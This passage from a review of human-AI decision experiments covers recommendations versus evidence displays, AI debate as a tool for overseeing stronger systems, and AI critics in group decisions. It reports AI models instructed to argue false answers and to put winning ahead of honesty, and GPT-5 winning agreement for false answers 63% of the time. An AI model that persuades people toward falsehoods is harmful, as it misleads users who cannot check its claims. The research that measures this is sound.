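The Brier score improved significantly, but people didn't necessarily choose the right price more often. Le and colleagues scored only the likelihood that a person gave to their chosen price. Someone who gave it 40% would score 0.36 if the choice was right and 0.16 if it was wrong (lower is better), so on hard questions people can score better by being less confident. A person who gave every chosen price exactly 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the groups. The evidence display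 may have improved scores mainly by making people suitably doubtful. Since everyone had AI support, the experiment also can't show whether any of the displays was better than none.

Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favours any format that makes people follow it less. They also balanced the houses so that the model was wrong as often when it was confident as when it was unsure. Strong evidence was therefore no more likely to be correct than weak evidence. With most models, confidence is at least some guide to accuracy, so this design removed one of the main benefits people could get from seeing how strong each case was. The two choices push the result in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell which had more influence.

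Misleading evidence can still lead people to the wrong answer when the AI's own answer is withheld, as with the high-priced house that everybody judged to be medium-priced. Such cases help explain why people who never saw the AI's answer still matched its mistakes 53% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed.

### How accurate the AI has to be for recommendations to win

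These rates make it possible to put numbers into the break-even formula. Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every price lowered over-reliance by 20.56 points (*D*) and raised under-reliance by 6.61 points (*R*). The break-even accuracy is therefore

*D* / (*D* + *R*) = 20.56 / (20.56 + 6.61) = 76%

Above that break-even point, people would do better with the recommendation. But with three prices, people who reject a wrong answer may pick the other wrong one. If a share *s* of these people choose correctly, and *s* is the same for both formats, the break-even point falls to *sD* / (*sD* + *R*). It is 61% when half of them choose correctly.

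The table applies the same reliance rates to AIs of different accuracy. Each cell gives the share of questions that people would get right with the recommendation, then with evidence for every price:

| The AI is right on | Every rejected mistake leads to the right answer | Half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of questions | 54% / 61% | 48% / 49% |
| 75% of questions | 68% / 68% | 65% / 63% |
| 90% of questions | 77% / 73% | 75% / 70% |

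Under the experiment's conditions, where the AI was right half the time, the evidence display does better than the recommendation by between two and seven points. It would have no advantage if fewer than about a third of the rejected mistakes led to the right answer. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, the recommendation does better by four or five points.

The reliance rates would probably change with the AI's accuracy, since people who know that an AI is nearly always right will presumably follow it more, whether it gives its answer or only its evidence. Suppose that with a better AI, over-reliance is 90% with a recommendation and 60% without one, and under-reliance is 5% with a recommendation and 12% without one. *D* is then 30 points and *R* is 7, so for a question with two options the break-even point moves up to 81%. Other changes in the rates could equally move it down. To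 find out, an experiment would have to give different groups AIs of different accuracy and let each group learn how accurate its AI was. None of the experiments described here did that.

### Evidence on request

Le and colleagues varied the recommendation and the evidence together. The group with a recommendation saw evidence for one price, while the group without one saw evidence for three. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) separated the recommendation from the evidence by testing five formats on 375 people in Germany. Participants read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as their age and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. They could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates.

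The AI was a simple statistical model. It gave its recommendation as a probability and its evidence as two lists, one of facts that raised the probability and one of facts that lowered it. Each list was shown as a chart and in words. In the format closest to Miller's proposal, people saw each list only after clicking a button for it.

| Format | People | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
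| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz predicted that evidence on request would do best. It had the worst average Brier score, but the test across all five groups found no significant difference (*p* = 0.154).

That test leaves some room for doubt. Kornowicz adjusted the *p*-value for multiple tests, so the unadjusted value was lower. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gap between evidence on request and the plain recommendation is about three standard errors, which usually counts as a real difference. But this is the largest of ten gaps between pairs of groups, and picking out the largest exaggerates it. Kornowicz also used a test based on ranks, which gives less weight to extreme scores, so a minority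 of very poor estimates may have produced much of the gap in averages. The safest reading is that evidence on request brought no benefit and may have done some harm.

One possible cause is that people didn't always look at the evidence. Of the 91 people who had to ask for it, 57 (63%) opened it in every round. They mostly clicked both buttons within a few seconds of each other, which looks more like routine than testing a hunch. If an assistant shows its arguments only when asked, over a third of users may sometimes decide without them.

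The other groups provide a cleaner test of the recommendation itself, because they saw the same evidence and differed only in whether they also saw a recommendation. Trials of medical decision aids lack this comparison. The group without the recommendation scored slightly better, 0.185 compared with 0.201 (lower is better), but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.033, so the recommendation made no detectable difference once people had the evidence. People took about 15 seconds longer per case with the evidence than with a recommendation alone.

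Withholding the recommendation also didn't visibly make people think harder about the case. When participants described how they had decided, those without AI named 3.1 facts on average, such as a university degree. The groups given a recommendation named about 2, and those given evidence alone or on request named 1.6 or 1.7. Kornowicz suggests that people in all the AI groups may have let the AI do some of the thinking. They may also just have had something besides the facts to write about.

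Several differences could explain why the result was less favourable than the one with house prices:

- Kornowicz's question had two possible answers, so any evidence against one was evidence for the other. Le and colleagues showed evidence for three prices, which a recommendation for one of them left out.
- Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen from the start. Evidence on request depends on people asking for it.
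- The income model was hardly better than the participants. It scored 0.178, compared with 0.200 for people working alone, which left little for any format to add.
- Kornowicz scored the probability of a definite event. Caution earned less than it did in the house-price experiment, where people could lower their score by being unsure of a wrong choice.
- Each person judged only four cases, compared with twelve, so individual scores were noisier.

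The accuracy of the two models may matter more than any of these. Kornowicz's model was on the right side of 50% for 15 of the 20 people, or 75%. The rates that Le and colleagues measured put the break-even point between the two formats at 76% for a question with two answers, so the formats should have performed about equally in Kornowicz's experiment. The match is partly luck, because the rates come from a different task and predict right answers instead of Brier scores. But it means that the two experiments don't contradict each other, since Le and colleagues used a set of questions on which the AI was right half the time, while Kornowicz used an AI whose accuracy was close to the break-even point.

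Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Under time pressure, 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians decided whether injured children in twelve simulated cases needed treatments such as a blood transfusion. They had either no AI, an AI summary of the patient's information, or the summary with a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong. They made significantly more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, while the summary alone produced no significant improvement over no AI. However, the two AI formats did not differ significantly from each other, so the result doesn't establish that adding the recommendation helped.

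The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many of the clinicians had already made up their minds, and some used it to check their decision. This is close to Miller's suggestion that the AI let people choose first and comment afterwards. Neither kind of AI support slowed the clinicians down. Overall, they preferred the format with recommendations, but they disagreed sharply about it. Some valued the check, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

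### Equal accuracy, different standards

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, where the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the formats, but speed did. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

The "hidden bias" was a fall in the criterion. Compared with the group that had no AI, the criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation, 0.34 lower with a recommendation and explanation, and 0.21 lower with a recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives. With AI but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference.

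All of these comparisons are with the group that had no AI. Benk and Miller report no direct test of the recommendation against the hypothesis-driven format, and one result can be significant and the other not even when the two barely differ. The gap between them is 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, and the gap has about the same standard error if the groups were of similar size. The gap is then about 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of two. For recommendations with explanations, the gap is 0.25, or about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The clearest evidence is therefore that a recommendation with reasons makes people say yes more readily than evidence without a recommendation does. The experiment does not settle whether a bare recommendation does too.

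Because people with no AI were so strict, the shift may have done no harm. The table shows what each criterion would mean for people with a sensitivity of 1, a value chosen for illustration, if half of the puzzles contained the theme:

| | Criterion | Themes found | False alarms | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.16 | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| Evidence, no recommendation | 1.07 | 28% | 6% | 61% |
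| Recommendation | 0.97 | 32% | 7% | 62% |
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.82 | 37% | 9% | 64% |

On these assumptions, people with no AI would miss three quarters of the themes. Given a recommendation with an explanation, they would find twelve more in every hundred, but also raise about four more false alarms. The gain in accuracy is small enough that an experiment of this size could fail to detect it.

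Benk and Miller's finding about change over time can also be read two ways. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Those who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, became less strict in the second half, while those who had no AI and those whose AI gave no recommendation did not. Benk and Miller value the stable standard because it comes from the person rather than the interface. But people who miss most of the themes and get feedback showing this should become less strict, so a stable standard could also mean that they failed to learn.

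They also conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task were more sensitive but no less strict. That shows that knowledge didn't change people's standard. Their conclusion would require evidence that recommendations shifted the standard of knowledgeable people as much as everyone else's. The participants were also members of the public whose expertise was being good at word puzzles.

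For a designer, the most useful comparison may be between the recommendation alone and the format that combined a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives. Both lowered the criterion by almost the same amount. Being able to explore the alternatives evidently didn't return people to the criterion they would have used without a recommendation.

### Adding reasons to a recommendation

If withholding the verdict trades one kind of mistake for another, a format that reduced both kinds would be better at any level of AI accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found one, at least for a single task. Every AI format in this 2026 comparison included the AI's answer, so it can't test withholding, but it does show how much the accompanying reasons can matter. Eighty students answered hard LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, on a set of ten that it got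 60% right:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's own explanation followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI. This result conflicts with Miller's premise that explanations have not fixed the problems with recommendations, and with the earlier LSAT results from Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations written by people added no significant benefit. One possible reason is that students can check a written argument against a written question, so a poor argument for a wrong answer exposes the mistake. Arguments for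 several options could also expose mistakes if readers checked them.

Showing the probabilities was the closest this experiment came to displaying all the options neutrally, and it did no better than showing only the answer. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were of little use for spotting mistakes.

The success did not extend to a second task, in which 100 students solved visual puzzles with missing shapes. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Those with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the formats did not differ significantly. Explanations in words were no better than the plain answer, perhaps because it is hard to check a sentence against a pattern of shapes. Both experiments had only 20 students per format, so the large effect on the LSAT questions should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

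Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the more familiar pattern with a similar kind of AI. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, gave an overall verdict that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the specifications. Half of each group also saw written explanations.

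The separate assessments let people see when the case for the verdict was divided. With them, people followed correct verdicts more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but overruled wrong ones less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). Both changes came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, where people treated the agreement as proof. When the assessments conflicted, people decided much as they would have without them.

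It was reasonable for participants to ignore the conflict in this experiment, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. This let them isolate the persuasive effect of agreement. Outside the laboratory, a conflict between two sources is often a real warning, and people might learn to use it.

The results also show that a display can meet the break-even condition by persuading people to accept more verdicts. People who saw only the verdict judged 61.8% of the cars correctly. Those who saw everything judged 66.9% correctly, although they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They followed right verdicts 9.6 percentage points more often and overruled wrong ones 8.4 points less often. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the first change outweighed the second. If the AI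 had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes would have made people less accurate. Even the best group was less accurate than someone who accepted every verdict would have been.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it means for the AI's reliability. An assistant that finds good arguments for both Aldine and Brook could likewise tell the owner how often its first choice has been wrong when the arguments were this close. This would give the owner a reason to treat the disagreement as a warning, which two lists of arguments alone don't.

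## Experiments in which language models argue opposing sides

The evidence displays tested so far presented cases for different answers but no rebuttals. In debate experiments, two language models argue for different answers and can rebut each other's arguments. A judge who doesn't know the correct answer then decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer. They assign that answer and deliberately choose a wrong one about half the time.

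Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A bicycle maker who reads a case for Aldine and a case for Brook relies on a similar assumption, because the two cases help only if sound arguments tend to be more convincing than unsound ones.

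### The early results

The first experiments had conflicting results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading arguments for two answers did not help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question and found that debate helped. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-expert judges in the 2024 experiment answered up to 88% of the questions correctly.

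The experiments differed in at least two ways. Parrish and colleagues used exchanges of only one or two turns, which left little room for rebuttal. The later experiments used longer exchanges, and the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see. A judge could therefore learn facts from the debate as well as compare arguments. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on tasks without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit of debate may come from the information that debaters pass on. Similarly, the groups choosing a pilot needed no disagreement once everyone had all the facts.

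Si and colleagues (2023) tried a simpler format for checking factual claims, in which a language model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance compared with a one-sided explanation, but people who saw both explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who used a search engine.

### Disputed claims about Covid and climate

Rahman and colleagues chose Covid, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. From 650 volunteers they picked 68 judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds of discussion with either one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges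 could ask questions, and the models could cite sources, including misinformation that supported the false side.

Each format produced 448 sessions, which took about eleven minutes each. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

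Debate also improved the judges' Brier score, from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy, which the paper emphasises, was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept that answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. However, the test of whether the two groups responded differently to the formats was not significant. The groups were also about equally accurate at the start, so their general views on Covid did little to predict how well they would judge these claims.

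The comparison between formats is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign judges to them. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had practice as well as being selected for care. Their accuracy before each session was only slightly higher, but careful people may get more out of any exchange.

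The consultant's accuracy matters even more for anyone designing an assistant. The published percentages imply that judges ended up right in 183 of the 218 sessions in which the consultant defended the correct answer (84%), and in 86 of the 230 in which it defended the wrong one (37%). If those rates held for a consultant that was right a share *p* of the time, then

accuracy = 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*)

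When *p* is about 70%, this equals the 70% that judges achieved with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79%, more than with debate. Like the earlier break-even figures, this calculation ignores any change in how much people trust a better adviser. An adviser that is wrong half the time is a reasonable model of a system nobody can trust, but not of an assistant that is usually right.

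The 2025 text reports climate results only for AI judges. A later abstract of the study, Rahman (2025), reports that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10% with human judges across Covid and climate claims. The advantage on Covid claims was 10 points, so it was presumably smaller on climate claims.

### Judges who start with little knowledge

Carro and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having each person judge only one exchange. Their 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, then argued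 for opposing answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

Three of the five arms asked people the same question before and after a debate, and two of those went on to a discussion. The sizes below are the ones that the published percentages imply:

| | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
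| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It probably overstates the effect, because that group started well below chance, and people who start unusually low tend to score closer to average the next time anyway. Pooling the first three rows gives a steadier estimate, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%. Since 58.6% is about three standard errors above chance, the debates probably did help, by about ten points. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The gap between 58.6% and 48.8% is only about 1.6 standard errors, mainly because so few people were in the consultancy arm.

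A ten-point improvement is useful, but these judges still got about four questions in ten wrong after reading a capable model's defence of the correct answer. Their confidence gave some indication of which answers were wrong. Among people who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the groups that Carro and colleagues analysed. Only 28% of the judgments reached that level of confidence.

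The same debates helped AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models did not change significantly. The contrast in the paper's title is partly due to different starting points, since most of the AI judges already knew the answers and the people mostly didn't. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

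They also told some models to hold a false belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that keeps its assigned belief may simply be following instructions. In the Covid study, AI judges with assigned personalities reached 78.5% accuracy after debate and did better than people. Whether a second model can reliably judge two arguments evidently depends on the model and the question. The human results matter more for users who read the arguments themselves.

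### When the model chooses its own side

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated the ordinary situation in which an assistant argues for the answer it has reached and the user knows that this answer is usually right. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer and then discussed the question with an OpenAI model. For each person, the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read one model-written argument for each answer.

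After the conversation, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not, but the test for an improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The model influenced people less if they had read both arguments. On average, the odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled, compared with a roughly fivefold rise among those who had not read them. People who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, and did not seem to be less accurate when it was right.

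That would be an improvement at any level of AI accuracy, but Recchia and colleagues found it in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The Brier score, however, was worse with the arguments, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. People can earn a fairly good score by deferring confidently to a model that is right three times in four, and the arguments made them less willing to do so.

Across both groups, participants still ended up right on only 72 of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly (37.5%), almost exactly the rate among judges who faced a wrong consultant in the Covid study. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies, combined information from different replies, or both. A more consistent model would give them fewer contradictions to notice.

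In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web, but the problem remained. They paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions for about 20 minutes each after reading an AI answer. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. Freelancers with the list got 73% right, those without it got 74%, and the AI got 75%. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

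According to Recchia and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern with AI judges. When the model could choose which answer to defend, adding an opponent did not consistently improve overall accuracy. Judges did better when the model was wrong but worse when it was right, so debate reduced over-reliance while increasing under-reliance.

### How strongly one-sided arguments persuade

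Debate can also look good because one-sided arguments are so bad, so it helps to know what effect they have by themselves. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

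The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but extreme persuasion did not raise reliance further. The extra agreement included at least as many wrong predictions as right ones, which would explain why accuracy did not change significantly. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% in the persuasive conditions, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so they had more opportunity to notice bad advice than most users do.

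Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much that feedback matters. In the third of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice on five of them. On the first four, the AI argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. The fifth was the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the AI argued against them. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

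| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. A model that had been wrong every time still persuaded nearly half of the students to abandon something they knew. Over all conditions, 42% of students gave way in conversation and 17% after a hint. The hint was a bare recommendation and the conversation added reasons, so the reasons accounted for most of the persuasion. An assistant that drops its verdict but still argues mainly for one supplier therefore keeps the more influential part of its advice.

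Whether argued alternatives can help depends on whether true arguments persuade better than false ones, and the results vary with what people already know. On the earlier questions, which students had answered confidently, conversation without feedback persuaded them 81% of the time when the AI argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. There was no such difference with hints, which suggests that the arguments themselves gave people something to check. But on the last question of the first experiment, where each of the 123 students had little confidence, the AI persuaded 76% of them when it was right and 82% when it was wrong.

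People who know little about a question may thus be unable to tell a good case from a bad one, and they are the people most likely to ask. Carro and colleagues, however, found that less confident judges gained slightly more from debate, though the difference was not significant. This may be because their judges read a rebuttal, whereas the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues heard only one side. An opponent can point out a flaw that an uninformed reader would miss. No experiment described here tested this explanation by varying only whether judges read a rebuttal.

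AI advisers may also be unusually good at defending falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, some people got advice from other participants and the rest from GPT-5. On the last question, human advisers won agreement 65% of the time for true answers and 33% for false ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The experiment could not establish that the gap between true and false answers really differed between human advisers and GPT-5, but listeners have little protection against a model that wins agreement for false answers 63% of the time.

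### Applying the results to everyday advice

The debates in these experiments had one correct answer, and one of the two debaters always defended it. An assistant can't guarantee that its alternatives include the best one, and it may present Aldine and Brook when a third supplier would be better than both. In a post on LessWrong, an online forum, Elasky and Nakasako report experiments with coding and reasoning tasks in which the debaters came up with their own answers, so both could be wrong. With weak AI judges, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as either format. When both sides were wrong, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading a debate strengthened that tendency. People may behave differently, but an owner who reads two polished cases could also forget to ask whether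 either supplier is good enough.

The models in the Covid study also had instructions to put winning ahead of complete honesty. A debater needs such instructions when its assigned side is false. An assistant doesn't have to keep defending an option, so it can avoid false balance by admitting that the case for Brook is weak.

Many personal choices differ more fundamentally from these tasks because the arguments on both sides can be entirely true. Suppose someone asks whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay near an ageing parent. A debater could expose a false statement about the salary or the cost of rent, and the results with human judges suggest that this would help. But once the facts are right, there may be no error left to expose, and more argument would only favour whichever side the model writes more movingly. The accuracy figures from these experiments do not measure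 whether debate helps with that part of the decision.

Users also get little feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually consult AI about things they don't know, and that the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many other causes. Someone who takes the job and is unhappy a year later can't tell whether the assistant argued badly or the new manager was difficult. Users will therefore seldom learn how far to trust an assistant's arguments the way the students did, by seeing the right answer within minutes.

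A format in between would use debate for the facts and leave the values to the user. The assistant could argue for each job, use each side to check the other's factual claims, and mark what remains in dispute. The two sides might agree on the salary, disagree about how often the user could afford to fly home, and be unable to settle how much those visits matter. The debate experiments measured only whether people picked the correct answer. To test this format, researchers would have to measure how well people's choices fit their own informed values, as the trials of medical decision aids do.

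## Experiments with AI devil's advocates and several AI advisers

An assistant can recommend one option and still give the user other arguments by adding a critic, a second opinion or a panel of other advisers. For the bicycle maker, this would resemble answer 3, "sign with Aldine" followed by the case against it, except that a different program might write that case.

### Criticising the AI or the group

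*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a first attempt to add a language-model critic to groups using AI advice. The 350 participants worked in 120 groups of two or three, and each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone. They then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and answered again. The majority's answer became the group's decision.

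GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, played the critic in some groups, while others had no critic. Depending on the group, it argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members held at first. It either posted only three short criticisms at the start of the discussion or replied whenever a member argued for the position it opposed.

Chiang and colleagues compared four critics with the groups without a critic. Only the interactive critic that opposed the AI improved accuracy significantly, by roughly half a question in eight, and its *p*-value of 0.047 was barely below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Even if no critic had any effect, four independent comparisons would produce at least one *p*-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time, so the result needs repeating.

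The critics that opposed the majority made no significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest the critics' arguments were unconvincing, or that being contradicted made members less confident and less willing to talk. Groups did have shorter discussions when the interactive critic opposed the majority than when it opposed the AI. People may also find it easier to accept that a machine is wrong than that they are. But only 17 groups had the interactive critic of the majority, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

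It isn't clear which kind of mistake the successful critic prevented. None of the critics significantly reduced agreement with RiskComp's wrong predictions. With the critic that posted its objections to the AI and then nothing more, groups agreed with RiskComp's *correct* predictions slightly more often, though this too could be chance (*p* = 0.062). If the effect is real, members may have trusted the prediction more because they found the objections weak, as they should when the advice is good.

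Chiang and colleagues had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment, RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of those defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others, but the critic mainly improved the groups' decisions about the others. The critic had access to RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training, so it could not warn the groups that some defendants were unlike those in its training data.

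Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) propose a better-informed critic in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, but have not tested it. The critic would receive the output of programs that explain the AI's predictions, so it could point out when two of these programs disagree about which fact mattered, or when a small change would reverse the prediction. For example, it could tell an owner that the recommendation would flip if their busiest month were a fifth busier, which is more informative than asking whether they had considered demand.

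### Second opinions and dissenting explanations

Earlier experiments gave people a second view alongside the AI's. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati showed people trying to spot fake reviews an explanation for the opposite of the model's prediction. This reduced over-reliance on the model without lowering overall accuracy. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin found that always adding a second opinion to an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without the increase in under-reliance.

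In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), Shuai Ma and colleagues compared an AI that made recommendations with one that only analysed the case and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI was performing well or badly. The analysing AI reduced both, but only when the AI was performing badly.

The break-even condition for withholding a recommendation therefore often applies to adding opposing advice as well. Letting people ask for a second opinion could improve the trade-off if they ask mainly when the first one looks doubtful.

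### Speaking for a junior colleague

Groups can also favor a view that no AI recommended. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 Korean volunteers into twelve groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers told the seniors to protect their company's stability, while the junior needed to impress with a bold choice. The seniors could award the junior a bonus, which made disagreeing with them feel risky.

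Each group discussed by chat whom to promote and which contractor to hire. During one of the two discussions, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument to the majority view about every eight messages. Juniors' satisfaction rose from 3.92 to 4.68 on a seven-point scale for the process, and from 4.08 to 4.96 for the outcome. Seniors were more satisfied too. Psychological safety, the sense that one can disagree without suffering for it, did not change significantly, and neither did workload.

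The same team had a more ambitious idea, which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, describe. The junior could send the AI a private message, and the AI would reword the objection and post it as its own. Because the AI also posted its own counterarguments, the seniors would not know that anyone in the group disagreed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, compared this relay with plain counterarguments, using 96 people in 24 groups. The juniors' averages, with ratings from 1 to 7, were:

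| | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe and more marginalised with it. They typed more, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, and they didn't send more messages. Some seniors said they had paid little attention to the AI because it wasn't a person, so juniors watched the group ignore their ideas. The relay also presented juniors' sincere dissent as a devil's advocate's, which is usually less persuasive.

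The counterargument results have less support than two independent studies would provide. The 2026 paper appears to include the 2025 groups, since the juniors' safety scores are identical and some of the same interview remarks appear in both papers. Only twelve juniors used each AI format. Counterarguments seem to lower psychological safety in the table because the "No AI" column covers all 24 juniors, but the 2025 paper reports a small rise, from 3.67 to 4.08.

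The decisions changed little, and across the 24 groups about 80% matched what the seniors preferred. One junior said that if the outcome would be the same either way, it was better to decide without the AI and "use less energy". Neither decision had a correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups should have changed their minds more often. Juniors may have been more satisfied because they valued a fairer hearing for its own sake, or because they were pleased not to be the only one disagreeing.

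### Choosing which reasons to show

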